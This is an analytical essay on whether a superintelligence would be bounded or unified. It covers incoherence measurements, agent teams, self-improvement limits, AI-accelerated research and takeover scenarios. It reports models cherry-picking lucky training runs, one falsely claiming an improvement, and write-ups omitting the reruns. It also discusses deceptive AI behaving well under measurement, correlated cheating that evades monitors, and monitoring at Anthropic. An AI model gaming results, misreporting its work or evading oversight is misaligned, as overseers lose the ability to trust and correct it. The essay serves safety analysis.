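| Earth-sized machine | 42 milliseconds | 1 nanosecond | 42 million |

A brain can therefore keep its parts roughly synchronized, but an Earth-sized machine running at this speed can't. Heat makes this worse by forcing large machines to spread out. According to the later post, a solid ball of processors giving off 100 watts per cubic centimetre would melt without active cooling if its radius were more than about 29 centimetres. Pipes and radiators would allow a bigger machine, but they take up space and so lengthen the delays.

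Slower machines are easier to unify. Sandberg notes that the human mind acts as a whole over hundreds of milliseconds, and calculates that a human-like mind running at normal speed could span up to 30,000 kilometres before delays became a problem. A signal could cross an Earth-sized machine and return in about 85 milliseconds, so the machine could coordinate all its parts several times a second, faster than people make most decisions. That would seem extremely slow from inside the machine, but a person dealing with it might notice no delay.

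Human brains work in layers. According to Sandberg, fast low-level systems handle most perception and action, and slower high-level ones step in when necessary. People attribute to conscious choice actions that lower levels began several hundred milliseconds earlier. Sandberg suggests that a much larger mind could add more layers and still be unified at the top.

The delay argument therefore shows that the parts of a large, fast machine must make many decisions locally and will often have different beliefs until messages arrive, but not that they will have different goals. The colonial governor could be completely loyal to the king, and a machine can copy its goals exactly into each of its parts. Delays in today's data centres are also much smaller, and developers already train single models on thousands of chips that work separately for a moment and then pool their results.

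### Do AI models fail consistently?

Sharing goals is possible only if the system has stable goals. The AI researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) doubted that intelligent systems would have them, and proposed the "hot mess theory" that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently.

Sohl-Dickstein tested the idea with a small survey. Four people listed 60 AI models, animals, well-known humans and organisations. Five others ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six more ranked them by coherence, without knowing the hypothesis. Within each category, entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

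The survey reported in *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* measured coherence by asking whether an entity seemed to pursue one fixed goal, whether its goals were consistent, and whether it undermined itself. Critics point out that these properties don't always occur together, since an intelligent agent may have many complicated goals and still pursue them efficiently. An agent's incoherence also does little to protect anyone weaker. One critic objected that the post's conclusion seemed to require that a more powerful agent can harm a weaker one only if it is also more coherent. Another observed that orcas have much more to fear from people than from nematode worms, even if the worms are more coherent.

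Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced these opinions with measurements of AI models. Sohl-Dickstein was one of the researchers. They gave a model the same task many times and divided its error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, added up over all questions $q$:

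$$\text{incoherence} = \frac{\sum_q \text{variance}(q)}{\sum_q \text{error}(q)}$$

For example, suppose the right answer to a question is 10, and three models try it many times.

| The model's answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 13 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0% |
| 11 and 15 equally often | 9 | 4 | 13 | 31% |
| 9 and 12 equally often | 0.25 | 2.25 | 2.5 | 90% |

The last model is both the most accurate and the most incoherent. This is possible because incoherence measures the kind of errors a model makes, not their size. A model that consistently pursued the wrong goal would have high bias and low incoherence.

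The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open-weight Qwen3 family, all of which are now well behind the best models. The tasks included science questions (the GPQA benchmark), general knowledge questions (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench) and questions about how a model would react to, for example, being switched off. They collected at least 30 attempts at each question or task. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula based on the probability the model gave each option. For software, they recorded which tests the model's code passed.

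*Reasoning length* had the clearest effect. When the researchers sorted questions by how long a model reasoned about them, incoherence rose with length for every model and kind of task. Harder questions usually lead to longer reasoning, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts was substantially more incoherent than the shorter half, though about equally accurate. Telling models to reason for longer, however, slightly reduced incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

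Model size had mixed effects. As Qwen3 models grew, they made fewer errors on all groups of questions. Their errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Gemma 3 showed a similar pattern on general knowledge, but Llama 3 did not become more incoherent on the hardest questions. Reasoning length predicted incoherence better than size did.

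The researchers also trained small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks ended up closer to the lowest point, but their bias shrank faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that these networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to keep moving towards it over many steps.

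Averaging several answers reduces incoherence. In tests with o4-mini, variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same. In the table's second row, averaging four independent answers would cut the variance from 4 to 1 and the incoherence from 31 to 10 percent. But an agent acting in the world often can't try something several times and average the results, because some actions, such as deleting a company's files, can't be undone.

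Hägele and colleagues predict that advanced AI's failures at complex tasks will more often resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They make an exception for systems that developers train towards a badly chosen goal. As such systems became more capable, their other errors would shrink, and consistent pursuit of that goal could become the main way they fail.

### What the critics say

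RobertM argues in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that the paper's measure of incoherence has little to do with what people normally mean by the word. A broken model that always gives the same wrong answer counts as perfectly coherent, while a superintelligence that almost never failed could count as highly incoherent if its few remaining errors were random. That kind of incoherence would do little to protect anyone whose interests conflicted with the superintelligence's goals.

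In the comments below the post, the researchers agreed that the term had caused confusion, and they revised their blog summary. One suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. But one of them maintained that random errors would still be less worrying than consistent ones, because a model that strayed from its training goal would be less likely to pursue the same wrong goal across copies and over time.

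They also disagreed about whether incoherence rises with model size. RobertM thinks it stayed the same or fell as models grew in most of the experiments, and notes that it fell for Gemma 3 on four of five groups of questions. The researcher replied that it rose with intelligence in two of three settings. But those two settings are the 2023 survey and the artificial task with small networks, and the evidence from actual language models is mixed.

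*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the result that answers vary more after longer reasoning. On many questions, a long chain of plausible reasoning can lead to more of the possible answers than a short one can. Longer attempts would then vary more whichever model produced them, so the result might be due mostly to the questions rather than the models. Another commenter found the result unsurprising, since harder tasks cause more mistakes and there is no reason for harmful goals to become more common at the same rate.

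Good behaviour can also be random. The best strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to choose unpredictably, and a measure based on the player's moves would count this as variance. The measure is more reliable for tasks with a single right answer, and the researchers mostly used it on those.

The researchers also argue that systems which steadily optimise one goal are extremely rare among all possible systems, so we shouldn't expect to get one without considerable effort. RobertM answers that systems which write grammatical English are just as rare, and developers train those all the time. One of the researchers accepts the comparison and says it supports their argument, because developers have to work for any such property. The exchange doesn't settle how well that work will succeed.

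A deceptive AI would be hard to detect with this method. The researcher argued that it would show up as bias, since it would consistently bring about an outcome people didn't want. But RobertM pointed out that it might behave well while anyone was measuring it, and then its remaining errors would look like ordinary mistakes.

The experiments are therefore good evidence that the models of 2025 often failed without following any stable plan. In one test, Sonnet 4 was asked a question about being disconnected and switched between two answers on almost every attempt, so copies of it wouldn't have agreed on what to do. The experiments are weak evidence about whether a much more capable system would have one set of goals, because the measure covers only failures, and an AI that seldom failed could be dangerously consistent the rest of the time.

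### Superintelligence as a group

A superintelligence might not be a single mind. Genewein and colleagues describe several possible routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, including one in which many human-level agents work together. A research institute can solve problems that none of its members could solve alone, and a large group of AI agents might similarly exceed the abilities of any one agent.

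Such a group could be a fully automated corporation that divides up its work and has goals distinct from those of its members, as some philosophers think human companies do. This corporation could come close to acting as a single agent. The group could also be a market in which agents buy and sell services without a central plan. A market would act much less like a single agent, because its buyers and sellers want different things, but it could still solve problems faster than any human organisation. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence would allow either.

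Genewein and colleagues expect central control to work better in AI groups than in human ones, because AI agents can exchange information much faster. An AI chief executive could in a sense talk to every employee, which would reduce the need for layers of managers. But if 10,000 agents each sent a 1,000-token report, the executive would have ten million tokens to read, roughly the length of 75 books. A model that can take in only several books at once would need summaries, and therefore something like middle managers.

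Developers already use teams of agents. Genewein and colleagues describe a team that looks for new uses for existing drugs by holding tournaments between rival hypotheses. Mathematics also suits teams, because all the agents can work towards the same theorem and a computer can check the proof, so they don't have to debate whether it is correct. Companies and governments rarely have such a clear test of success.

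Adding agents can also make results worse. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across 180 combinations of models, tasks and arrangements, giving teams and single agents the same token budget. On financial analysis, which agents can easily divide up, teams with a central coordinator did about 81 percent better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse. Extra agents brought little benefit, or did harm, once a single agent's success rate on a task reached about 45 percent. Errors multiplied more in teams whose members worked independently than in teams with a coordinator to check them.

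These results support the idea that AI groups face some of the same kinds of limits as human groups. Ten people can search ten archives faster than one person can, but they can't usefully write one sentence together. The exact figures will have dated, because the models have since improved a great deal. According to Genewein and colleagues, today's AI groups gain mostly by doing many things at once, not by having real specialists, and it is unclear whether that will change.

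Agents in a group can also change one another's behaviour. Genewein and colleagues list as an open problem how to defend networks of agents against persuasion cascades, in which one agent persuades another, which persuades the next, and against members that mislead the rest. A developer who tested each agent separately could therefore misjudge the group. If one agent's cheating persuaded others to cheat, for example, many agents could behave alike without a common plan. Dividing a system among many agents wouldn't necessarily make it safer.

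### Are copies one agent or many?

Genewein and colleagues allow a single superintelligence to consist of millions of running copies. Two copies can easily have opposite aims, which is a reason not to count them as one agent even though they have the same code and training. If a buyer and a seller use the same model to negotiate, one copy tries to lower the price and the other tries to raise it. The copies also learn different things as they work, so their beliefs diverge unless they keep exchanging information.

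Whether copies of an AI system act as one agent depends on what their goals refer to. If each copy's goal is to cure a certain disease, one copy will give its computer to another that has made more progress, and together they will behave much like one agent. If each copy's goal is to finish its own assignment, they will compete for the computer, even though the same words, "finish my assignment", describe every copy's goal. Today's models get most of their immediate aims from instructions, so a developer can create either situation with the same model.

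Averaging answers from many copies of a model removes random errors but not the model's bias, so a thousand copies can all be wrong in the same way. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much near-identical models can gain by working together, because human groups benefit partly from their members' differences. Hägele and colleagues cite evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models improve, so using several different models might help less than hoped.

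Shared flaws can make copies act together without communicating. Suppose each of 10,000 copies has a 1 percent chance of cheating on a task. If they cheat independently, about 100 will cheat, and the others might notice. If they all react to the same rare feature of the task, none will cheat on 99 tasks out of 100, and all 10,000 will cheat on the remaining one. Someone who watched a few dozen tasks would probably see no cheating.

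## What changes in predictions of superintelligence

Premise 4 is that predictions which assume an unbounded or unitary intelligence are mistaken, or at least unsupported. It matters only for forecasts that make one of those assumptions. Four predictions are common in warnings about superintelligence, and each has an extreme version that no finite agent could fulfil and a moderate version that one might.

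| Prediction | Extreme version | Moderate version |
|---|---|---|
| Runaway self-improvement | The AI's ability grows without limit | Its ability grows very fast for a while, then levels off far above the human level |
| Decisive advantage | One perfectly unified system can do whatever it likes | One system, or a group of copies, becomes stronger than all its rivals together |
| Relentless pursuit of one goal | The AI judges every action by its effect on a single goal | The AI has many goals, and at least one of them always gives it a use for more resources |
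| Near-perfect forecasting or persuasion | The AI foresees events in detail and can talk anyone into anything | It does somewhat better than the best people, millions of times over |

### What Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares assume

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* doesn't assume an agent without limits. Its definition of superintelligence requires only that an agent greatly outperform humans, and its equation for the speed of self-improvement includes a term for how hard the next improvement is. Bostrom also discusses worlds in which many AIs compete.

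Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are more pessimistic in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), but they too assume that a superintelligence's advantage over humans has limits. They describe it as far more capable than any human at almost every kind of prediction and steering where humans leave much room for improvement. The AI in their fictional takeover has to run many copies of itself, recruit human helpers and build up its power in stages.

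So premise 4 doesn't refute either book. But people discussing such books often answer every proposed safeguard by saying that a superintelligence would find a way round it, and the premise does count against that reply. No superintelligence can beat a careful child at noughts and crosses. For any other task, anyone who gives that reply has to show that an AI could outperform humans by enough to defeat the safeguard.

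### Runaway self-improvement

In a passage that Vinding quotes, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon wrote in 2012 that an AI better than humans at designing AI could start a feedback loop, because each improvement would also improve "the intelligence that does the improving". Bostrom's equation for this process is

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

where $I$ is the system's intelligence, optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving it, and recalcitrance is how strongly it resists improvement. If the AI supplies most of the effort, optimisation power rises with $I$. With constant recalcitrance, the result is exponential growth. If improvements also get easier as the AI gets better, growth can be faster still, for example

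$$\frac{dI}{dt} = kI^2 \qquad\text{so that}\qquad I(t) = \frac{I_0}{1 - kI_0t}$$

Genewein and colleagues call this kind of growth hyperbolic. If $I$ starts at 1 and $k$ is 0.5 per year, intelligence reaches 2 after a year, 4 after a year and a half, and 8 after 21 months. After two years the formula gives infinity, which is where the idea of a technological "singularity" comes from.

No real system can follow this formula to the end. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to bend the curve into an S-shape long before the singularity, and say that nobody knows where this would happen for AI research. But the case for fearing runaway growth doesn't depend on the last part of the curve. If growth followed the formula for ten doublings and then stopped, $I$ would rise about a thousandfold in slightly less than two years. The units are doubtful, as with any single measure of intelligence, but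 the importance of a limit still depends on how many doublings fit below it and how long each one takes.

### Vinding's economic argument

Vinding argues that the doublings would be slow because the ability to achieve goals depends on the tools of a whole economy, and improving one tool doesn't improve them all. Strong versions of the self-improvement argument treat human programmers as the main obstacle to better machines. Vinding doubts this, and adds that even if a million times as many agents suddenly started writing software, other obstacles, such as making enough hardware and supplying enough energy, would soon take its place. To get past those, the agents would have to help improve the entire economy, which everyone is already trying to do. He therefore thinks that asking whether intelligence can explode amounts to asking whether the economy can.

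Computer scientists use Amdahl's law to calculate the effect of such an obstacle. If a fraction $p$ of a job becomes $s$ times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

If AI does 90 percent of a job a hundred times faster, the whole job goes only about nine times faster. Even an infinitely fast AI could make the whole job at most ten times faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an example at the company, where Claude produces so much code that human review has become a bottleneck.

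Intel, Naam's example of self-improvement so far, uses its own chips to design better ones. Better chips let its engineers run more detailed simulations and hand more of the design work to software. Yet this never led to runaway growth, and Intel's percentage growth slowed as the company got bigger. Naam sees the same pattern at most large technology companies, including in Google's revenue, staff and servers. He thinks this happens because feedback that speeds up growth usually meets feedback that slows it down. Vinding adds that even companies of this size are a tiny part of the world economy and depend completely on the rest of it.

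The example is a good answer to the claim that self-improvement must lead to an explosion, but it has two weaknesses. One is that Intel's chips sped up only part of the work. Intel could not run its engineers on faster hardware or copy its best designer overnight. A developer of AI researchers could do both, so $p$ in Amdahl's law, the share of the work that is sped up, would be much larger.

The other weakness is that steady growth can still be enormous. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, which multiplies to a factor of roughly 37 billion. People don't usually call this an explosion because it took so long, but it transformed what they could do with computers.

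Vinding's efficiency figures also apply to some machines more than others, and the machines that AI runs on have the most room to improve. Engines can get only a few times more efficient, but chips are very far from their physical limits, and software has no comparable known ceiling. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of three or more each year.

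Vinding also points out that computers have added a huge amount of cognitive ability to the world over several decades, while economic growth has slightly slowed. This is evidence that cognitive ability alone doesn't drive growth. But for most of that time computers could do only a narrow range of tasks and people had to do the rest, so by Amdahl's law we should expect a modest effect. It is weaker evidence about machines that could do nearly all cognitive work.

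Anthropic takes the possibility of full self-improvement seriously, but it accepts much of Vinding's point about the wider world. It writes that greater intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use, or make an election happen sooner than the constitution allows. An AI's cognitive ability could therefore rise very quickly inside a laboratory while its ability to achieve goals outside it rose much more slowly. Vinding's argument is strongest against people who treat these two abilities as the same.

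### How much AI now speeds up AI research

Anthropic has published more about this than most developers. It reports that Claude wrote over 80 percent of the code merged into its codebase as of May 2026, and that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with AI as without it. Anthropic thinks the eightfold and fourfold figures both overstate the true gain.

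In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* added an index of how much of the company's research AI does. According to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic listed about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and had Claude rate how far AI had automated them. Claude "led" 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, and at least collaborated on more than 90 percent. It did none of the work with full autonomy. Because Claude rated its own work, an outside check would be valuable.

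METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks looking at Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the result. Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributed 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 times when the analysis included other companies' models. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the coming year. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

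Speed can double while the amount of code grows eightfold, because coding is only part of an engineer's work. Suppose an engineer spends half the day writing code and half deciding what to build, and every project needs fixed amounts of both. If coding took no time, the engineer could finish only twice as many projects and would write only twice as much code. Thomas Kwa of METR applies this reasoning to Anthropic's figure, although some of his colleagues disagree with him. If this reasoning is roughly right, an eightfold increase means that engineers now produce a lot of code they wouldn't have bothered with before. Anthropic describes one such case, in which Claude made over 800 fixes to a class of errors, work that an engineer estimated would have taken a person four years.

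Epoch AI tested a harder part of research, having a new idea and making it work (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave 3,000 hours of processor time each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 and asked them to invent a technique for the later stages of training a language model. It compared the results with a technique from a recent paper that neither model had seen. In that technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

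On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the gain from the human technique. The method also made training much slower, and adjusting for this lowered the figure to 15 percent. Fable 5's method brought no improvement, although the model claimed one. Both models had repeated almost identical training runs and kept the luckiest results. Fable 5 described these reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own.

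Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, didn't fully match the human paper's results, even though they had probably seen the paper during training. This suggests to Owen and Bye that models struggle to carry out ideas as well as to come up with them. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* also criticizes most tests of automated research for covering narrow tasks where success is easy to check. Newer models also fall short on more ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), none of six models met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its own employees on real tasks from its office.

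Claude is extremely good at improving something when a program can measure success. When told to speed up code that trains a small model, Claude Opus 4 made it three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Choosing what to try and recognising when a result is only luck are still harder for Claude. In 129 cases where a researcher at Anthropic had gone off course, Mythos Preview suggested a better next step 64 percent of the time. In 127 cases where the researcher had chosen well, Claude models did better only about 20 percent of the time.

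Anthropic answers that most progress in AI comes from trying things, seeing what breaks and fixing it, not from brilliant ideas, so automating the routine work could be enough to keep speeding up progress. That is plausible but hard to test with the available data, because one measured doubling in speed doesn't show whether a second will follow. Ho and Whitfill, also of Epoch AI, asked how much faster AI would advance if a million AIs, each better than the best human researcher, worked on it. They concluded that the data behind the debate are weaker than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve them.

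### A decisive advantage for one system

Bostrom's version of this prediction is that one project might get so far ahead that it could take control of the world. This requires only a big enough lead, not unlimited ability. The size of the lead depends on how fast capability grows. If two projects follow the same exponential path and one is six months ahead, the leader is $2^{6/d}$ times as capable, where $d$ is the doubling time in months. The leader is 1.4 times as capable if capability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. A decisive advantage is therefore much more likely if self-improvement is fast, so the economic argument against fast growth also counts against this prediction.

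The leader would also have to overcome everyone else together, including other AIs. If a company produced 1 percent of the world's output and doubled its production every year while the rest of the world grew by 3 percent a year, it would take about seven years to match everyone else combined. Governments and competitors would notice well before then. If the company doubled its production every month, it would take less than seven months. It would also need others to keep selling it raw materials.

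Vinding gives three reasons to think that a quick takeover becomes harder as technology advances: the AI's rivals would have more powerful technology, the AI would have more technology to master, and people would know more about the dangers and how to counter them. He also doubts that raw cognitive ability is what wins power. John von Neumann was one of the most gifted mathematicians who ever lived, but Vinding thinks that putting him in charge would have been a poor way to take over the world.

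The point about mastering technology is the weakest, because an AI that has read every manual could learn to use existing tools faster than any person. The point about rivals holds only while they keep up with the AI.

Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They distinguish intelligence from "techne", the ability to solve problems using resources such as tools and technology. Human intelligence has hardly changed over history, but techne has grown enormously, and it varies more between people than intelligence does. A machine would therefore pass the least capable people long before the most capable, which would give organisations time to learn to control it. This is reasonable if machines improve slowly, but a machine that improves fast enough could cross even a wide range quickly. A machine with an internet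 connection can also start with much of the techne that people have already built up.

A decisive advantage may not require a single agent. Bostrom calls the result of such an advantage a "singleton", a world with one decision-making body at the top, and he counts a world government as one possible form. A government can command an army even when its ministries disagree. Similarly, a group of AI copies would need only enough agreement to act together against outsiders and to avoid fighting one another afterwards. Anthropic describes another possibility, in which a self-improving model comes to dominate the economy by spreading through it. Its copies might have no plan to take over, but do more and more of the work until human labour mattered little.

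### One goal, pursued relentlessly

The best-known version of this prediction is Bostrom's AI that turns the world into paperclips. Of the four predictions, this one relies most on assuming that the AI is a unitary agent, and the argument from goal achieving weakens it most. A finite agent has to balance several aims, it can protect itself from exploitation without ranking every outcome on one scale, and today's models often fail without following any stable plan.

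Much of the danger remains if an AI has many goals instead of one. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to have a tangle of preferences that nobody chose, because training shapes its behaviour without directly specifying its goals. On their account, it doesn't help if most of those preferences are easy to satisfy. An AI that wants a hundred things, and can have ninety-nine of them with one computer, still has a reason to acquire a second if more computers always help with the last. This is the usual argument for instrumental convergence, which requires an agent to have an open-ended goal but allows it to have others.

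Limits would not necessarily make an AI easier to satisfy. Simon's bounded agents stop searching when they find an option that is good enough, but an agent can stop searching for options and still pursue its goal indefinitely. A company with a deadline will accept the fourth advertising slogan it thinks of, and then go on trying to increase its profits for the next fifty years. Similarly, an AI can settle for a rough plan and still pursue its goal to the point of covering the planet with factories.

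Limits make such an agent less relentless. It will sometimes forget what it was doing, pick a bad subgoal, or use its resources on the wrong problem. Its pursuit of a goal might look more like an empire's than a chess engine's, with long periods of expansion interrupted by blunders and changes of policy. Outsiders would have more chances to notice and intervene, though empires sometimes harmed their neighbors despite such interruptions.

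### Forecasting and persuasion

Few researchers predict that an AI would foresee everything, but many scenarios rely on an AI that is very good at anticipating how people will react and at persuading them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case against such scenarios in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). In their view, AI will spread gradually and stay under human control, much as electricity did. Genewein and colleagues mention this view as a serious alternative to their own scenarios. It holds that AI would matter about as much as the internet or smartphones and that societies would have time to adapt.

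Narayanan and Kapoor think human limits matter as much as they do in chess in few real tasks. They predict that AI won't do much better than trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think forecasting is hard mainly because events depend too much on chance, and persuasion is hard mainly because people resist when something important is at stake.

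*AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a reply from the *AI 2027* team, whose scenario has AI research automating itself within a few years, rejects both the slow spread of AI and the idea that human ability is near the ceiling. General argument can't settle the dispute about the ceiling. Every forecast has a limit, just as nobody can predict a fair coin better than half the time, but it would take forecasting contests between people and AIs to find out whether the best people have reached that limit for elections. The two teams later wrote a joint article agreeing that truly general, human-level AI would not be a normal technology if someone built and deployed it soon. Much of their disagreement is thus about when such systems will arrive and how quickly people will use them.

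Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the ceiling, an AI could gain a great deal from a small advantage that it used many times. For example, a trader with a 52 percent chance of winning each even-money bet can expect to be 400 dollars ahead after 10,000 independent one-dollar bets. The total typically varies by only about 100 dollars, so the trader has almost no chance of losing money overall.

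An AI could also manipulate many people without being unusually persuasive. If its letters fooled only one reader in 10,000, 50 million letters would fool 5,000 people, and it could tailor each letter to its reader. Anthropic lists a similar danger in a world where AI research is largely automated: influence operations could tailor their manipulation to each person on a scale that no human team could match.

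The prediction about self-interest also leaves out many useful kinds of persuasion. Most people who help a criminal by opening an infected attachment think they are doing their jobs. Others help because somebody pays them. An AI with money and a plausible story could recruit many helpers without overcoming anyone's resistance, though it would still fail with a particular person, such as an officer with strict orders to guard a weapon. Plans that need one specific person to give in are less likely to work than plans that need any few people out of a million.

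### How bounded agents can do harm

Some disasters are less likely if a superintelligent AI is not an unlimited optimiser. An AI that can't foresee everything may try to seize power too early and fail, which would warn people. If its abilities grow more slowly, laws and safety research have more time to catch up. But an AI doesn't need unlimited abilities to be dangerous in a conflict. One that thinks a hundred times faster than its opponents has the equivalent of over three months to consider each day's events, so it can make mistakes regularly and still be better prepared than they are.

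The number of AIs could matter more than their speed. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware, more investment and better algorithms together multiply the effective amount of computing by about ten each year. If this went on for ten years, which is far from certain, the total would grow by a factor of ten billion. That would be enough to run, for each AI running today, more copies than there are people on Earth. Each copy would still have finite memory and limited time, but those limits would not make so many copies much less dangerous to an opponent.

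Ali Minai, an engineer who studies intelligence in animals and machines, agrees with much of the argument from goal achieving and finds the result alarming. *Bounded Alignment* (Minai, 2025) argues that any generally intelligent agent will need perception, memory, a world model and drives of its own, as animals do. A robot in a nursing home can't ask for instructions at every step, so it has to form its own subgoals and improvise. Minai argues that the same abilities would let it deceive and disobey. He concludes that nobody can make such an agent perfectly safe, and that the best we can hope for is behaviour that is almost always acceptable to almost everyone, which is roughly what we expect of decent people and trained animals.

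That standard is less reassuring for machines than for people. A person who behaves acceptably 99.99 percent of the time is a pleasant neighbour, but an AI that does so over a billion decisions still makes 100,000 unacceptable ones. According to Anthropic figures reported by IT之家, the company's agents made more than a billion decisions internally in August 2026, and a monitoring system blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000. Many of the blocked actions may have been harmless, and the system may have missed some harmful ones.

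The people who supervise AI are bounded agents too. At Anthropic, after AI agents have acted, a second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and people review only the 50 or so with the highest priority. No team could read all 100,000, so the company has to rely on other AI systems to choose what its staff review. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July 2026 models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

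Large numbers of agents can also do damage that none of them intends. Fishing crews who compete for the same cod can wipe out the stock, even though every crew would prefer the fish to survive. AI agents that bid against one another for electricity, land or attention could harm people in a similar way. Each agent would be doing roughly what its owner asked, so there would be no single rogue system to find and remove.

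Humans are the clearest example of a dangerous bounded agent. People forget things, argue, plan badly and rarely agree on a goal, yet they have driven many other species to extinction. Settlers in New Zealand wiped out the moa, a group of giant flightless birds, within roughly two centuries of arriving. They did so unintentionally, by using tools to hunt the birds for food faster than the birds could breed.

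Vinding thinks that humans came to dominate other animals through their hands, speech, upright walking and a brain that can absorb culture, and that people usually give the brain too much credit. If so, an intelligent machine without the other traits is less of a threat than the comparison with moas suggests. Unlike the moa, people also build the machines, own the power stations and can study the danger before it arrives. How long they keep these advantages depends on how much of this work they hand over to machines.
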